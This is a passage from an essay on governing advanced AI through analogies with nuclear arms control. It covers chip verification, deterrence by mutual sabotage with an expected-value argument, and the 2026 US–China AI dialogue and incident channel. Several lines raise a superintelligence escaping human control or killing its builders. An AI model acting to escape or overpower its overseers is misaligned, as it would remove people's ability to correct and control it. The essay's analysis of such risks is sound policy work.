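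Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, another thousand warheads add little, and it doesn't need to match a rival that builds more. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI stops bringing an advantage. Political leaders seem to agree. President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred name for AI, super intelligence (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). Nuclear parity helped to calm the superpowers, but Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, because each has a reason to hurry. Still, even a country with far better AI could not safely conquer a nuclear power unless its AI could find and disable the other side's missiles and submarines.

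Uranium is scarce, and the plants that enrich it are hard to hide. The nearest equivalents for AI are the advanced chips used for training, which only a few companies can make. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied how governments verified nuclear treaties, thinks AI could become about as easy to check if inspectors concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in time. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Theft is also a greater risk, since anyone who steals a finished model has most of what the builders made, while someone who stole a bomb design in 1945 still had to make the plutonium. Controlling chips would therefore help, but less than controlling uranium does, and it would help even less if developers learned to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

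Private companies lead AI development, while governments owned the early nuclear programmes. One advantage is that a government can make its own companies test their models, report accidents or buy insurance without asking any other country. The works on domestic regulation in Hatz's review are fairly optimistic that such rules can build on what has worked in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. But more organizations can build AI than could build a bomb, and stopping them would cost much more, because there was hardly any atomic industry to close in 1946. Frudd reports that after the November summit in China, Trump told a Fox News correspondent that he was open to reasonable rules for AI, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

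Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that future technologies may provide no comparable demonstration before governments have to decide how to control them, and that AI accidents can sound theoretical or fantastic. Agreement is harder to reach without such a demonstration, which in the nuclear case probably also helped to create the norm against use. The incidents of 2026 are warnings, but they killed nobody, and people can reasonably disagree about what they imply about future harm.

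Yudkowsky and Soares believe a superintelligence would kill its own builders. A government that accepted this would not need a threat of retaliation to deter it from building one. If governments shared this fear, it could replace a treaty more easily than in 1945, because a nuclear first strike offered some hope of winning. But most of the governments and companies involved don't accept the claim, and they may not be persuaded in time without a visible demonstration.

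Some items on Zaidi and Dafoe's list favor agreement. They judge that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests are less sharply opposed. AI research is also more public than the Manhattan Project was. This openness would make it harder for officials to misjudge a rival as badly as Groves did, but it also makes dangerous methods harder to contain.

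### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage holds each state back. The paper argued that this situation already existed in rough form, because no great power would let a rival try to dominate the world with superintelligence or risk losing control of it.

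The sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference in training, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and end with missile strikes. To keep the system stable, the paper proposed that governments build data centres away from cities, explain in advance how they would escalate, and let others see enough to be sure nobody was making a bid for dominance.

The idea has two strengths as a substitute for a worldwide halt. It requires no trust, and it would work against a project that was dangerous by accident as well as by design. It could also lead to a treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. They also argue that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the great powers agree on what stability would mean.

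Its main weakness is that losing a data centre is much less frightening than losing a city. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain from reaching superintelligence first, *L* its loss if the project is sabotaged, and *q* the probability that sabotage stops it. The state is better off not trying only if *q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*. If the gain is ten times the loss, *q* has to be above about 91 per cent. Brodie's version of deterrence could work with a small chance of retaliation because the loss was so large compared with the gain, but with AI the gain is the larger of the two.

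A figure above 91 per cent would be hard to reach. The rival has to notice the project in time, decide to attack and succeed. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all three is only 73 per cent. Defenders of the idea can reply that the rival may get a second try, which would raise the chance to 93 per cent, just above the threshold, if the two attempts were independent. But they would hardly be independent, because a government that had survived one attack would protect its project better against the next.

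Critics have focused on these steps. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that superintelligence deterrence "has an observability problem". A state might miss a breakthrough that needed no giant data centre, or attack a harmless project by mistake. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote that mutual sabotage of AI "probably won't work". Sabotage might set developers back only months, since they can keep copies of a model in several places.

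The decision to attack may be the least likely step. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own soil, so the threat may not be credible. Covert sabotage would be safer for the attacker, but a hidden threat deters less well. Hatz also describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure might let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires that such attacks remain possible, so a government can't fully adopt both ideas.

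Sabotage could still delay a reckless project, especially if rivals discovered it early. But it is a much weaker substitute for world government than nuclear deterrence, and it does nothing to make a superintelligence safe once someone builds it. In a November 2026 essay, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people in every field, and he asked AI researchers to leave the "default path". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes the essay.

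### What the American–Chinese dialogue has produced

The United States and China, the two governments best placed to agree on limits, opened new talks on AI in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Within a week, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue".

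Neither announcement defined an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed similar tasks for the November talks and added deadlines for reporting and some consequence for governments that failed to report.

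Trump and Xi discussed AI in person in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI "under human control".

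TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. It also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more military actions than that earlier promise, but is less clear about what it covers.

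The *United Daily News* of Taiwan reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. In December the *Free Press Journal*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

The talks have so far produced a promise of a channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. If it worked, the channel would help keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not slow the development of AI or let either side inspect the other's laboratories. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security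 Council official, told a panel that September's results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
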